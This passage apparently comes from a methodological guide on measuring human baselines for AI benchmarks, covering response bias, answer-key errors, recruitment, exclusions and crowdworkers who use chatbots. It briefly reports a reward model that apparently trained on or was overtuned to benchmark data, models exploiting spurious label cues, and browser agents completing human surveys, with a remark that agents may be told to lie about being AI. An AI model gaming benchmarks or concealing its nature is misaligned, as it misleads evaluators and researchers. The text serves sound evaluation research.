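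GPT-4.1 nano scored 54.1% and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. But nano was much more accurate on positive strings, because it tended to answer "yes" while GPT-4.1 tended to answer "no". The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini also tended to answer "no". On a test made up mostly of negative strings, GPT-4.1 would have scored far higher than nano without being any better at the task.

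A model's leaning can also depend on the items. For nano and GPT-4.1 mini, the share of "yes" answers grew with the length of the string, and nearly all their answers to the longest strings were "yes". A subset of short strings would therefore give a misleading picture of both models. In *RELIC*, some grammars could not produce strings of every length, so the positive and negative strings also differed in length. When a feature like length affects the answers, researchers should balance the classes within each level of that feature. Both models date from spring 2025 and newer ones may lean differently, so researchers have to measure the leaning of each model.

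Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person distinguishes the classes and how much they favour one answer. It assumes that each item gives the person some evidence for "yes". Positive items give more evidence on average, but the distributions for positive and negative items overlap. The person answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confused with the share of positives found, also called sensitivity.

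Both quantities come from the hit rate H, which is the sensitivity defined above, and the false-alarm rate F, which is one minus the specificity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The criterion c is positive for a leaning towards "no", negative for a leaning towards "yes" and 0 for neither.

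For the person in the table, H is 70% and F is 10%, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38. For the model, H is 90% and F is 30%, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.38. On this account they are equally good at telling the classes apart, and the whole 16-point difference in accuracy at 10% prevalence comes from their different thresholds. If either used the threshold that maximises accuracy at that prevalence, it would score 92% but miss 62% of the positives.

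The formulas assume that both distributions are normal with the same spread, and a small baseline has too little data to check this. They also break down when somebody finds every positive, because z(100%) is infinite. A common fix replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the number of positives. A perfect score counts as 95% with ten positives and 99% with 50. The change from 95% to 99% alone raises d′ by about 0.7, which is another reason to include enough positives.

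### How rare targets change people's answers

People move their threshold when positives are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a scanned bag. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's threshold shifted towards "no" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Their discrimination barely changed (the difference was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction is very consistent. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

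The study *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports rates for the same people under both conditions. When half the trials had a target, they found 58% of the targets and were right on 98% of the trials without one. When 10% of the trials had a target, the figures were 40% and 99.6%. By the formulas above, these averages give a d′ of about 2.3 in the first case and 2.4 in the second, while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

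These figures can also be used to test reweighting. Reweighting the results from the balanced condition predicts an accuracy of 94.0% at 10% prevalence, close to the actual 93.6%. But it assumes that people would still find 58% of the targets, and they found far fewer. A balanced test may therefore overstate how well people detect something rare in their work.

In visual search, people can miss a target by giving up too early, which makes it different from labelling texts. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, used a task closer to a classification benchmark. On a phone app, 803 people judged single images of skin lesions as melanoma or a harmless mole, in blocks of 80. Melanomas made up 20% or 50% of a block, and participants were not told which. In some blocks they learned after each image whether they had been right.

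With this feedback, people leaned more towards "mole" when melanomas were rare, and missed more of them. Without it, the threshold hardly moved (c was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%), and chance could easily explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial, so a baseline without feedback is less prone to this problem.

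People's thresholds can still shift when they get no feedback. Wolfe describes earlier experiments in which people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people without feedback began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Something similar could happen with labels that have vague boundaries, such as whether a comment is rude.

If the test set is balanced, the practice set should be too, because Wolfe found that the effect of feedback carried over from one block to the next. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people leaned more towards answering "mole" in the next block, whatever it contained, and after a block with feedback and many melanomas they leaned towards "melanoma". The time between the blocks made no significant difference. A lopsided practice round with feedback, like the one the GLUE workers had, could therefore shift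 people's answers on the test.

Examples that people only read may be less likely to shift their threshold. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, people who classified the items themselves moved their threshold towards the more common class, while people who only observed barely moved it.

There is less evidence about telling people the class split outright. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from instructions affect visual search differently than expectations from experience. Neither that work nor Wolfe's experiment measures how knowing the split affects accuracy on a text benchmark. In the worked example, a person who knew that only 10% of the items were positive could go from 88% to 92% accuracy just by answering "yes" less often. Researchers should therefore give the split to both people and models,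 or to neither. The GLUE baseline broke this rule on WNLI, where only the workers had a hint about the split.

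## Checking the answer key against people's answers

Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all measure agreement with the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. One item in MultiRC, the SuperGLUE reading task, asks what changes the motion of a moving object. Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues found that its key counts "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who gives both options the same answer is marked wrong on one of them.

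A low human score can mean that the items are hard, the participants were careless, the instructions were unclear, reasonable people disagree about the answer, or the labels are wrong. Unless difficulty alone explains it, the score either understates what people can do or measures agreement on questions with no single correct answer.

### How often people agree with published labels

In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer items from established benchmarks that give each item one correct label. For the revised journal version (2026), they drew 30 items at random from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people recruited on the website Prolific.

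| Benchmark | Options | Average answers per item | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 10 | 88% |
| BigToM (characters' beliefs and actions) | 2 | 9.5 | 82% |
| Irony identification | 2 | 9 | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 2 | 7 | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 2 | 22 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 11 | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 3 | 6 | 68% |
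| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Social support | 3 | 11 | 45% |

The average over the nine benchmarks was 69.7%. On social support, people agreed with the key only 45% of the time. That was still better than chance, because the task has three answers (unsupportive, neutral and supportive) and guessing gives 33%. Ying and his co-authors describe the 45% as below chance because they take the chance level to be 50%.

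The participants moved sliders from 0 to 100 instead of picking labels, and the researchers converted the positions into answers. On most two-choice tasks, the answer depended on which side of 50 the slider was. For social support, the cut-offs were 33 and 66. Where the options were separate statements, each had its own slider, and the highest-rated option counted as the answer.

This conversion could have lowered agreement. A participant who rated a remark 60 for supportiveness was counted as answering "neutral", but might have picked "supportive" from a list. In one Social IQA item, Jan comes over one night and searches the house because she is scared of a robber. Most participants gave high ratings to all three explanations ("be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure"), so small differences between their ratings determined whether they were scored as correct.

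Other disagreements do not depend on the cut-offs. Participants rated "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 on average for supportiveness, but its label in the key is unsupportive.

The study used only sliders, so it can't show how people would have scored on multiple-choice questions. Researchers making a baseline can avoid this problem by asking for a label and then a confidence rating.

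In the 2025 version, agreement was lower, at 63.5%, across 240 people and ten benchmarks. Leaving out the tenth benchmark cannot explain the rise by itself, because agreement on that benchmark would have had to be about 8%. The answers or the scoring must also have changed, so neither average is precise to within a few points.

### Finding the cause of a low score

To find out why a score is low, researchers need each person's answers, with a confidence rating and a one-sentence explanation for each answer. Tedeschi and colleagues recommended collecting written reasons partly because people pay more attention when they have to give them. Researchers also need at least two experts to answer the items independently, without seeing the key. The table lists the typical signs of each cause.

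| Cause | Spread of answers | Confidence | Written reasons | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item | Scattered, or bunched on a tempting wrong answer | Usually low | Guesses, or a mistake an expert can point out | Agree with the key |
| Careless people | The same people also miss easy items | Unrelated to accuracy | Missing or irrelevant | Agree with the key |
| Unclear instructions | Split, with each person on the same side across similar items | Often high | People define the label differently | Split until they get a definition |
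| Real disagreement | Split even with clear instructions | Often high on both sides | Same definition, different judgement | Also split |
| Wrong label | Most people choose the same other answer | High | People cite the same evidence | Agree with the people |

When most people confidently disagree with the answer key, the item may be misleading or its label may be wrong. Telling which requires both the reasons people gave and the experts' judgments.

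Confidence helps to separate disagreement from doubt. Ying and colleagues found irony items on which people's ratings clustered at both ends of the scale and their confidence was high. One item that split people was "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one." People may have understood the remark differently, which would be ambiguity in the item, or they may have had different ideas of what counts as irony, which would be ambiguity in the task. Better instructions could remove ambiguity in the task.

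Model answers can help researchers decide which items to send to the experts. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. On a hard item with a correct label, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. On an item with a wrong label, they match it less often. Land and Bikel modelled the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key as

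P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates models, c is the rate for very weak models and d is the rate for very strong ones. They fitted each item twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better.

About 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, against 3% of the rest. These figures are based on GPT-5.4's assessments, which combined the judgements of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, this method will flag a correct label, so experts should make the final decision.

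### The ceiling that label errors impose

Suppose that a benchmark has two classes and that 8% of its labels are wrong, scattered at random. A flawless judge disagrees with the key on all of those items and scores 92%. A judge who is right 95% of the time can match the key by being right where it is right or wrong where it is wrong:

0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878

This judge scores about 88%. In general, with true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels,

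score = e + (1 − 2e) × a

With 8% of the labels wrong, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.84 points to the score. Random errors therefore lower good scores and shrink the gap between people and a model. Researchers who know e can solve the formula for a. For example, a score of 85% would imply a true accuracy of about 92%.

This correction fails when the errors follow a pattern, as they do in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report that seven volunteers spent about two years checking every label against written criteria. They found errors in 10.5% of all labels, 31% of letter labels and 1.5% of résumé labels. Most of the pages they moved out of the letter category were memos. A person who can tell a letter from a memo would therefore be marked wrong on many "letters" but almost no résumés.

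### How a model can beat a flawless judge

A model that has learned the key's systematic errors can score above this ceiling. In the two-class example, suppose a model is right on 97% of the items with correct labels and repeats the key's mistake on 75% of the others. It scores 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 95%, three points more than the flawless judge, although its true accuracy is only 91%.

Something similar has happened on RVL-CDIP, where the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. The reviewers moved 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages to a different category. A judge who agreed with the reviewers would be marked wrong on all of these pages and could score at most 97.1%. The best model was marked wrong on only about 480 pages, so if the reviewers are right, it was marked correct for giving the wrong category on at least 686 pages.

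Larson and Leach found that the model LayoutLMv3 gave the original wrong label on 76% of the 1,166 mislabelled pages and the corrected label on 16%.

Part of the explanation is that the pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and the parties stamped identification codes on them. Documents with neighbouring codes tend to belong to the same category, and a classifier that used only the codes was right 69% of the time. Erasing the codes lowered image models' scores by 12 to 18 points on pages that fitted no category, fitted several or left the reviewers unsure, and by 2 to 4 points on the other pages. The models had used the codes mainly where the page's content did not support the label. A person who hasn't trained on thousands of labelled pages can't use the codes this way.

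Language models that have not trained on a benchmark's own examples have less chance to learn the mistakes in its labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot replies with a human label for the better one. Three models disagreed with about 37% of all the labels, but with 73–83% of those that another model had confirmed as wrong. On those items, the models lost marks for answers that were probably better than the labels.

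But a model may have been exposed to the benchmark. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that rates answers, often to train other models) that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Researchers can run the same check on their own benchmark by measuring how often each model agrees with the labels the experts rejected, since high agreement is a warning sign.

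### What recent audits have found

Benchmarks commonly have error rates of several per cent. The technical report *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, contain errors. The report's own audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 items from 15 Arabic benchmark sets, and the share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across sets. Translation caused some of the errors because it can change which answer is correct.

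The highest rate was in medicine. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an automated auditor on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. Of the 1,047 test labels, 279 (26.6%) were flagged as suspicious by at least four of the five copies. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed at that stage, which supports the method, but seven cases are too few to confirm the rate.

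These figures depend on who does the checking and how strictly. In HH-RLHF, one model confirmed 191 test errors, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118 and all three on only 38. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), automated judges missed almost all of the errors that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs.

Land and Bikel traced many errors to automatic labelling rules and to older datasets whose mistakes had carried over into new benchmarks. A recent benchmark may therefore contain old errors even if its creators were careful, so researchers should check it.

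### Correcting, dropping or keeping the disagreement

If the experts can establish the right answer, correcting the label is better than dropping the item. On RVL-CDIP, for example, LayoutLMv3 scored 94.8% with the original labels. When Larson and Leach dropped all 4,719 test pages with wrong or doubtful labels, its score rose to 97.2%. When they corrected the 1,166 pages that had a clear answer and dropped only the rest, it scored 94.6%. Dropping all 4,719 pages had removed those on which the model repeated the mistakes in the answer key.

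Items with no correct option have to be removed, unless the benchmark can offer "cannot be determined" as an answer. The MedCalc auditors suggested relabelling such items as "N/A" instead of discarding them. This keeps more items but changes the task, so people and models both have to answer again with the new option.

If informed people disagree for good reasons, researchers can keep the item and score against the distribution of human answers. Tedeschi and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide beforehand whether they want annotators to apply one fixed definition or to give their own views. Disagreement under a fixed definition suggests that the guidelines need work, whereas disagreement between annotators' own views is part of the result.

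Suppose 60% of people call a remark ironic. A model that always outputs "ironic" is correct under a majority-vote key, but its answers are 40 percentage points away from the human distribution. A model that outputs "ironic" in 60% of its runs matches the distribution, which makes it more human-like but not more accurate. A small baseline rarely has enough people to score models against the human distribution. With five people per item, the observed share who call this remark ironic has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

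Researchers should not review only the items people missed, because this inflates human accuracy. Suppose people are right on 90% of 1,000 two-choice items, and 80 labels are wrong. People match 828 of the 920 correct labels and, by mistake, 8 of the wrong ones, so they disagree with the key on 164 items. Reviewers drop the 72 of these with wrong labels and another 23 as arguable. A quarter of the items people got right are just as arguable, but they stay in because nobody reviews them. People now score 836 out of 905, or 92.4%, while an equally accurate model that errs independently would score 89.3% on the same items. If the researchers dropped every item people missed, people would score 100%.

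Reviewing only the items that models missed gives the models a similar advantage. Keeping only items with unanimous human answers, as one GLUE analysis did, also favours people. The fairest approach is for the experts to review every item that people answered, which is feasible because a human baseline is small. If that is still too much work, they can review every item that either people or any model missed, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors remain.

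Reviewers should give their own answers before they see the key or anyone else's answers, and researchers should set the rule for changing a label before the review starts. For example, they might change a label only if two experts independently choose the same other answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a test set corrected under such a rule. The test set's creators published which items they inspected, what each reviewer chose and how they resolved disagreements, so that others can trace every change. Researchers should then rescore people and models with the corrected key and report both the original and new scores.

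## Recruiting participants with the right background

A human score describes the people tested, and different people can get very different scores on the same items. So researchers should write down the claim they want to make before they recruit anyone. That claim determines the participant pool, the population they recruit from.

For a claim about people in general, participants need only the background the task assumes, such as fluency in its language. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models short comprehension questions in 12 languages. One item stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. For comparison, they recruited 40 native speakers of each language, 480 in all. People's estimated accuracy was between 94% and 98% in every language,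 while GPT-4o's ranged from 94% in Spanish to 59% in Japanese. The English speakers' score would have been a fair estimate for the other eleven groups, but the researchers had to test all twelve to learn that.

To support a claim that a model could take over a job, a baseline needs participants who do that job now. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied the work of checking AI systems for problems such as deceptive answers and unsafe plans, using 416 people recruited from Prolific's "AI taskers". *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used the same pool, describes its members as experienced in testing and evaluating models. In the first study, the vote of three such workers matched the answer key on 62.5% of 3,957 items, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model. This comparison is useful to anyone who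 pays such workers, but it is weak evidence of how specialists in each of the six subject areas would do.

Researchers who can't settle on one pool of participants can test several and report them separately. Li and colleagues recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers for AwarenessBench. Separate results let readers see how much the human baseline depends on background, although groups of 12 give only a rough idea of the differences.

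### Where to find people

Most small baselines use one of the five sources in the table.

| Source | Cost | Relevant knowledge | Independence | Prior sight of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Low, and many people are available quickly | General, and stated occupations are hard to check | High | Unlikely for new items, though regular workers may have labelled similar data |
| Students | Low | Good in their own subject | Low if they work with the researchers | Possible if items come from course material |
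| Professional contacts | Often nothing | Often good | Low, since they may know what the researchers hope to find | Possible if they have heard about the project |
| Paid specialists | High for slow items | Best, if their field matches the items | High | Possible if items come from published work in their field |
| The authors | Nothing | High, including how the labels came about | None | Almost certain |

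A benchmark's authors make poor participants, even though they know the task best. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against testing members of the research team, because they have systematic biases about how to do the task. Authors can still take the test as a pilot to find broken items, as long as the baseline excludes their scores.

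Specialists may have seen test items before, which is easy to overlook. The linguistics students who outscored crowdworkers on CoLA, for example, may have seen some of its textbook sentences in class. For an experiment on learning to recognise new objects, Cowley and colleagues accepted only people who had never taken part in one of their laboratory's tasks. If such screening isn't possible, researchers can ask participants which items they recognised and report the score with and without those items.

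For short items, specialists cost less than researchers might expect. If five people each label 100 items at one minute per item, the work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes in total. At $15 an hour, which several recent studies paid crowdworkers, that costs $125. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $336,000 and 7,380 expert hours on building its benchmark, or about $46 an hour. At that rate, the same labelling would cost about $380. The difference becomes serious when each item takes ten minutes, or when researchers have to spend weeks finding suitable people.

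Students, friends and colleagues usually form a convenience sample, a group chosen because it was easy to reach. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested such a sample of 30 adults on 60 items about spatial structure. Participants averaged 80.8% at finding the face opposite a marked one on an unfolded cube, 68.8% at counting the blocks in a tower (including hidden ones) and 64.3% at counting the connected regions in a grid. GPT-5.5, the better of two models, scored 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3% on these tasks with its reasoning turned off, on a larger set of 300 items per task.

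Lin rightly states that the sample tests whether people can interpret the items and does not estimate the ability of the population. The scores show that adults can understand the three tasks and often solve them, but the gaps of 21.5 to 36 points describe only these 30 people. A confidence interval would not solve this problem, because it accounts for chance in drawing people from a pool but not for differences between the pool and the population.

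### Expert readers of AI-written text

The choice of participants can change human accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether people could tell articles by journalists from articles by language models. They prepared five batches of 60 articles. Half of each batch came from eight American publications, such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Models wrote the other half, using the titles and subtitles of the real articles.

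The participants were freelancers from the website Upwork. They saw the articles in random order and without titles. For each one, they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Nobody received training or learned which answers were right. They earned $2 per article, or about $15–30 an hour.

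Five people with different backgrounds read the first batch, in which GPT-4o had written the AI articles. Four of them either did not use language models or did not use them for writing. These four caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so their balanced accuracy was about 52%. One of them worked in finance and operations and used models every day, which suggests that general familiarity with language models isn't enough. The four rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed their low accuracy.

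The fifth person edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues based an expert profile on this person and recruited ten more native English speakers who fitted it. All ten often used language models, had edited the models' output and had a professional background in writing or editing.

The ten then read five articles from the first batch that at most two of the original five people had judged correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch. Four of those five reached the required 90% over all 60 articles. Together with the original high scorer, they became the study's five experts.

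As a group, the experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch. The paper reports their false-alarm rate as 4.0% in a table and 3.3% in the text, a difference of one judgement out of 150. The individual results average 3.3%.

The same five people read the other four batches. In the table below, the averages come from their individual results.

| AI articles written by | Caught by the majority vote | Caught by the average expert | False alarms by the average expert | Caught by Annotator 3 |
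|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 94.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% |
| o1-pro | 96.7% | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| o1-pro, with instructions for sounding human | 100% | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% |

The majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, an AI article labeled as human. The average expert was right on about 91%.

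The four new experts qualified by scoring at least 90% on the first batch, so that batch is not a fair test of them. The vote was wrong on only one of the other 240 articles, which they did not have to pass to qualify. The average expert also did about as well on the next two batches as on the first. Selection therefore probably inflated the first result very little, as expected, because few people could reach 90% on 60 articles by luck.

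Annotator 3's results show the risk of relying on one specialist. They qualified with exactly 54 out of 60 and did very well on the next two batches, but then caught only five of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 in the last batch. According to their written explanations, they had taken informal language such as contractions and slang as a sign of a human writer, and o1-pro used it too. A baseline from this expert alone would have put human accuracy on the last batch at 48%, whereas the vote of five experts got all 60 articles right.

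The paper's title says that frequent users of ChatGPT for writing are accurate detectors, but only four of the ten new recruits passed. The other six may not all have been poor detectors, since five failed a test made of unusually hard articles and the sixth may have narrowly missed the 90% mark. Still, the evidence supports the narrower claim that some frequent users are extremely good detectors and that a short test can find them.

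How automatic detectors compare with people depends on which of these groups researchers choose. Over all 300 articles, the better version of the commercial detector Pangram caught 99.3% of the AI articles, the same share as the experts' vote, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones. It was more accurate than the average expert, while the four non-experts were close to guessing on the one batch they read. Russell and colleagues present their experts as an upper bound on what people can do without training, and later papers should treat the experts' result the same way. The models all date from 2024, and experts who recognize one model's writing may need to be tested again on the next model.

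### Screening by credentials

Credentials such as a degree or job title are the easiest way to screen participants, but they are only indirect evidence that someone can do the task, and they can be very broad. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) recruited 161 people on Prolific by self-reported occupation. One eligible category covered therapists, well-being counsellors, nutritionists and personal trainers, and teachers and human resources staff also qualified. That range may be reasonable for judging everyday advice, but results from this group would not support claims about mental health professionals.

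For SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues tried to match specialists to individual subfields. The benchmark has 405 questions, 40% of them multiple-choice, about the outcomes of real experiments in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists wrote the questions from papers that appeared after March 2025, and a separate group answered them for the human baseline. Of the people who answered, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. These percentages fit a group of 39 people, which would include seven physicists for nine physics subfields.

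The paper says that participants answered questions within their area of active research, but its list of their specialisms by subfield suggests a looser match. Zoology appears among the specialisms for particle physics and quantum physics, and "Digital Technologies Applied To Education" appears under catalysis. Some of these labels may describe only part of a person's background. But there were only seven physicists for the nine subfields, so not every subfield could have had its own researcher.

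This matters for the main comparison, in which the specialists scored about 20% and the models between 14% and 26%. If many specialists were working outside their own field, the human figure is too low an estimate for experts in each subfield, though it might still be fair for well-qualified scientists in general. People did worst in chemistry, at 8.8%, compared with 23.2% in biology and 26.0% in physics. Poor matching could have contributed, but chemistry was also the hardest field for the models on average.

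A simple check is to ask participants how close each question is to their own work and report accuracy on the closest questions separately. Researchers should also ask whether participants have read the study behind each question, because people are more likely to have read studies close to their own work and may remember the result instead of predicting it.

### Screening by performance

A qualifying test measures the relevant skill directly. Researchers should draw its items the same way as the benchmark's and leave them out of the human score. The score is then a fair estimate of accuracy for people who would pass the test, but not for everyone who might apply.

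If half the applicants have a true accuracy of 60% and the other half 90%, the average without screening is 75%. If a qualifying test admits exactly the stronger half, the average is 90%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes all applicants and the second only those who passed. A paper should therefore report how many people took the test, how many passed and what the threshold was, because the number of participants alone doesn't show how they were selected.

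Selecting people by their performance on the scored items inflates the result, just as reporting the best performer does. Suppose everyone in a group has a true accuracy of 80% and answers 20 items, and the researchers keep only those who get at least 17 right. About 41% will pass, and their average score will be 88%. The same people would average 80% again on new items.

The remedy is again to use fresh items, as Russell and colleagues did with their last four batches. Removing participants as "low-quality" because their accuracy was low raises the human baseline in the same way.

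### Pay, attention checks and exclusions

Pay should reflect how long the work takes. Cowley and colleagues timed pilot participants to set a price per task that came to roughly $15 an hour. Li and colleagues paid $70 for a test of up to five hours, or at least $14 an hour, but only to people whose answers passed their quality checks. *When AI Gives Advice* paid $8 an hour, which seems low for participants recruited for their professional experience.

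Making pay depend on the quality of answers gives people a reason to try, but honest participants can lose pay if their answers look suspicious. It is safer to pay everyone who finishes and decide separately whose answers to analyse.

An attention check is a question that anybody who reads it can answer, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. It should not be one of the scored items, or researchers will again be removing people for getting benchmark questions wrong. Excluding people for a single failed check can also remove attentive participants. If an attentive person fails 5% of checks, they have a 14% chance of failing at least one of three, but less than a 1% chance of failing two or more. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* excluded people who failed one of three checks, which removed four of its 424 participants. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026),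 a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, excluded a participant's answers to a set of 30 posts only if they had failed two of its three checks.

Researchers should set exclusion rules before they see any scores. Otherwise, they can try several reasonable rules and keep the one that gives the result they expected. *When AI Gives Advice* followed a published plan to exclude anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens. Moskvina and colleagues excluded 39 people for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or response times under a second or over a minute. They then recruited replacements to keep 40 speakers per language. Time limits need some care because a slow participant may be thinking. Reporting the human score with and without the excluded people shows how much the score depends on the exclusion rules.

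### Participants who use language models

Some online participants give the questions to a language model, so their answers measure the model's accuracy instead of their own. Suppose people would score 75% unaided and the model scores 95%. If 8% of participants copy all their answers from the model, the human average rises only to 76.6%. If 84% do, it rises to about 92%, and the model's measured lead shrinks from 20 points to about 3.

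In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in summer 2025. They suspected AI use in 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together or were the same person. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, but the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

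Other estimates for Prolific are also fairly low. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their records of completed Prolific studies. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a small share of the workers, but researchers routinely approved them. The workers had volunteered their chat histories, though, and people who break the rules may be less willing to do that. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion by chatbots, Pangram flagged 6.1% of 1,500 participants for using AI to write some or all of their text.

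Researchers often rely on weak signs of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and 28 of the 44 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that AI users are faster.

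Copying and pasting was a better sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text as many times as there were open questions. They also flagged anyone who admitted using AI. On Mechanical Turk 38.8% admitted it, while on Prolific nobody did, not even the people whose copying and pasting looked suspicious.

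These methods work less well for a classification benchmark, because participants only click on labels. They can copy an item into a chatbot, or photograph the screen, and then click on the answer without pasting anything. Researchers can still record copying. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* turned away participants who copied item text during an initial comprehension check, and flagged 38% of those who started. That figure probably overstates AI use, since people also copy text to look up a word. Researchers can also ask for a one-sentence reason with each label, which gives them some writing to examine and helps to explain low scores.

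Simple open questions can also reveal AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked what shape a red ball is, about 80% of the suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". When they asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people. These patterns will probably change with each new generation of models, so they are better used as a reason to look more closely than as a rule for excluding people.

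AI use does not always raise the human score. On a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answered correctly, only 67.4% of suspected AI users were right, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think these people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Researchers therefore can't correct a baseline by assuming that AI users answered as well as a model would.

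Asking people not to use AI is free and may help. On Prolific, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none when the survey made this request, though the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

The request also deterred some browser agents, AI systems that can fill in a survey by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 ordinary surveys but none of the 30 that asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. When the agents finished a survey, they nearly always reported that they were AI. Newer agents may behave differently, especially if their users tell them to lie.

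Researchers should choose in advance which signs they will use to flag participants, and report how many people they flagged. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* repeated its planned tests without the 92 participants Pangram had flagged, and the results changed little. With five or ten participants, a researcher can use the more reliable method of holding the session in person or watching it over a video call, which is rarely practical with several hundred crowdworkers.

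## Giving people and models the same task, and recording the conditions

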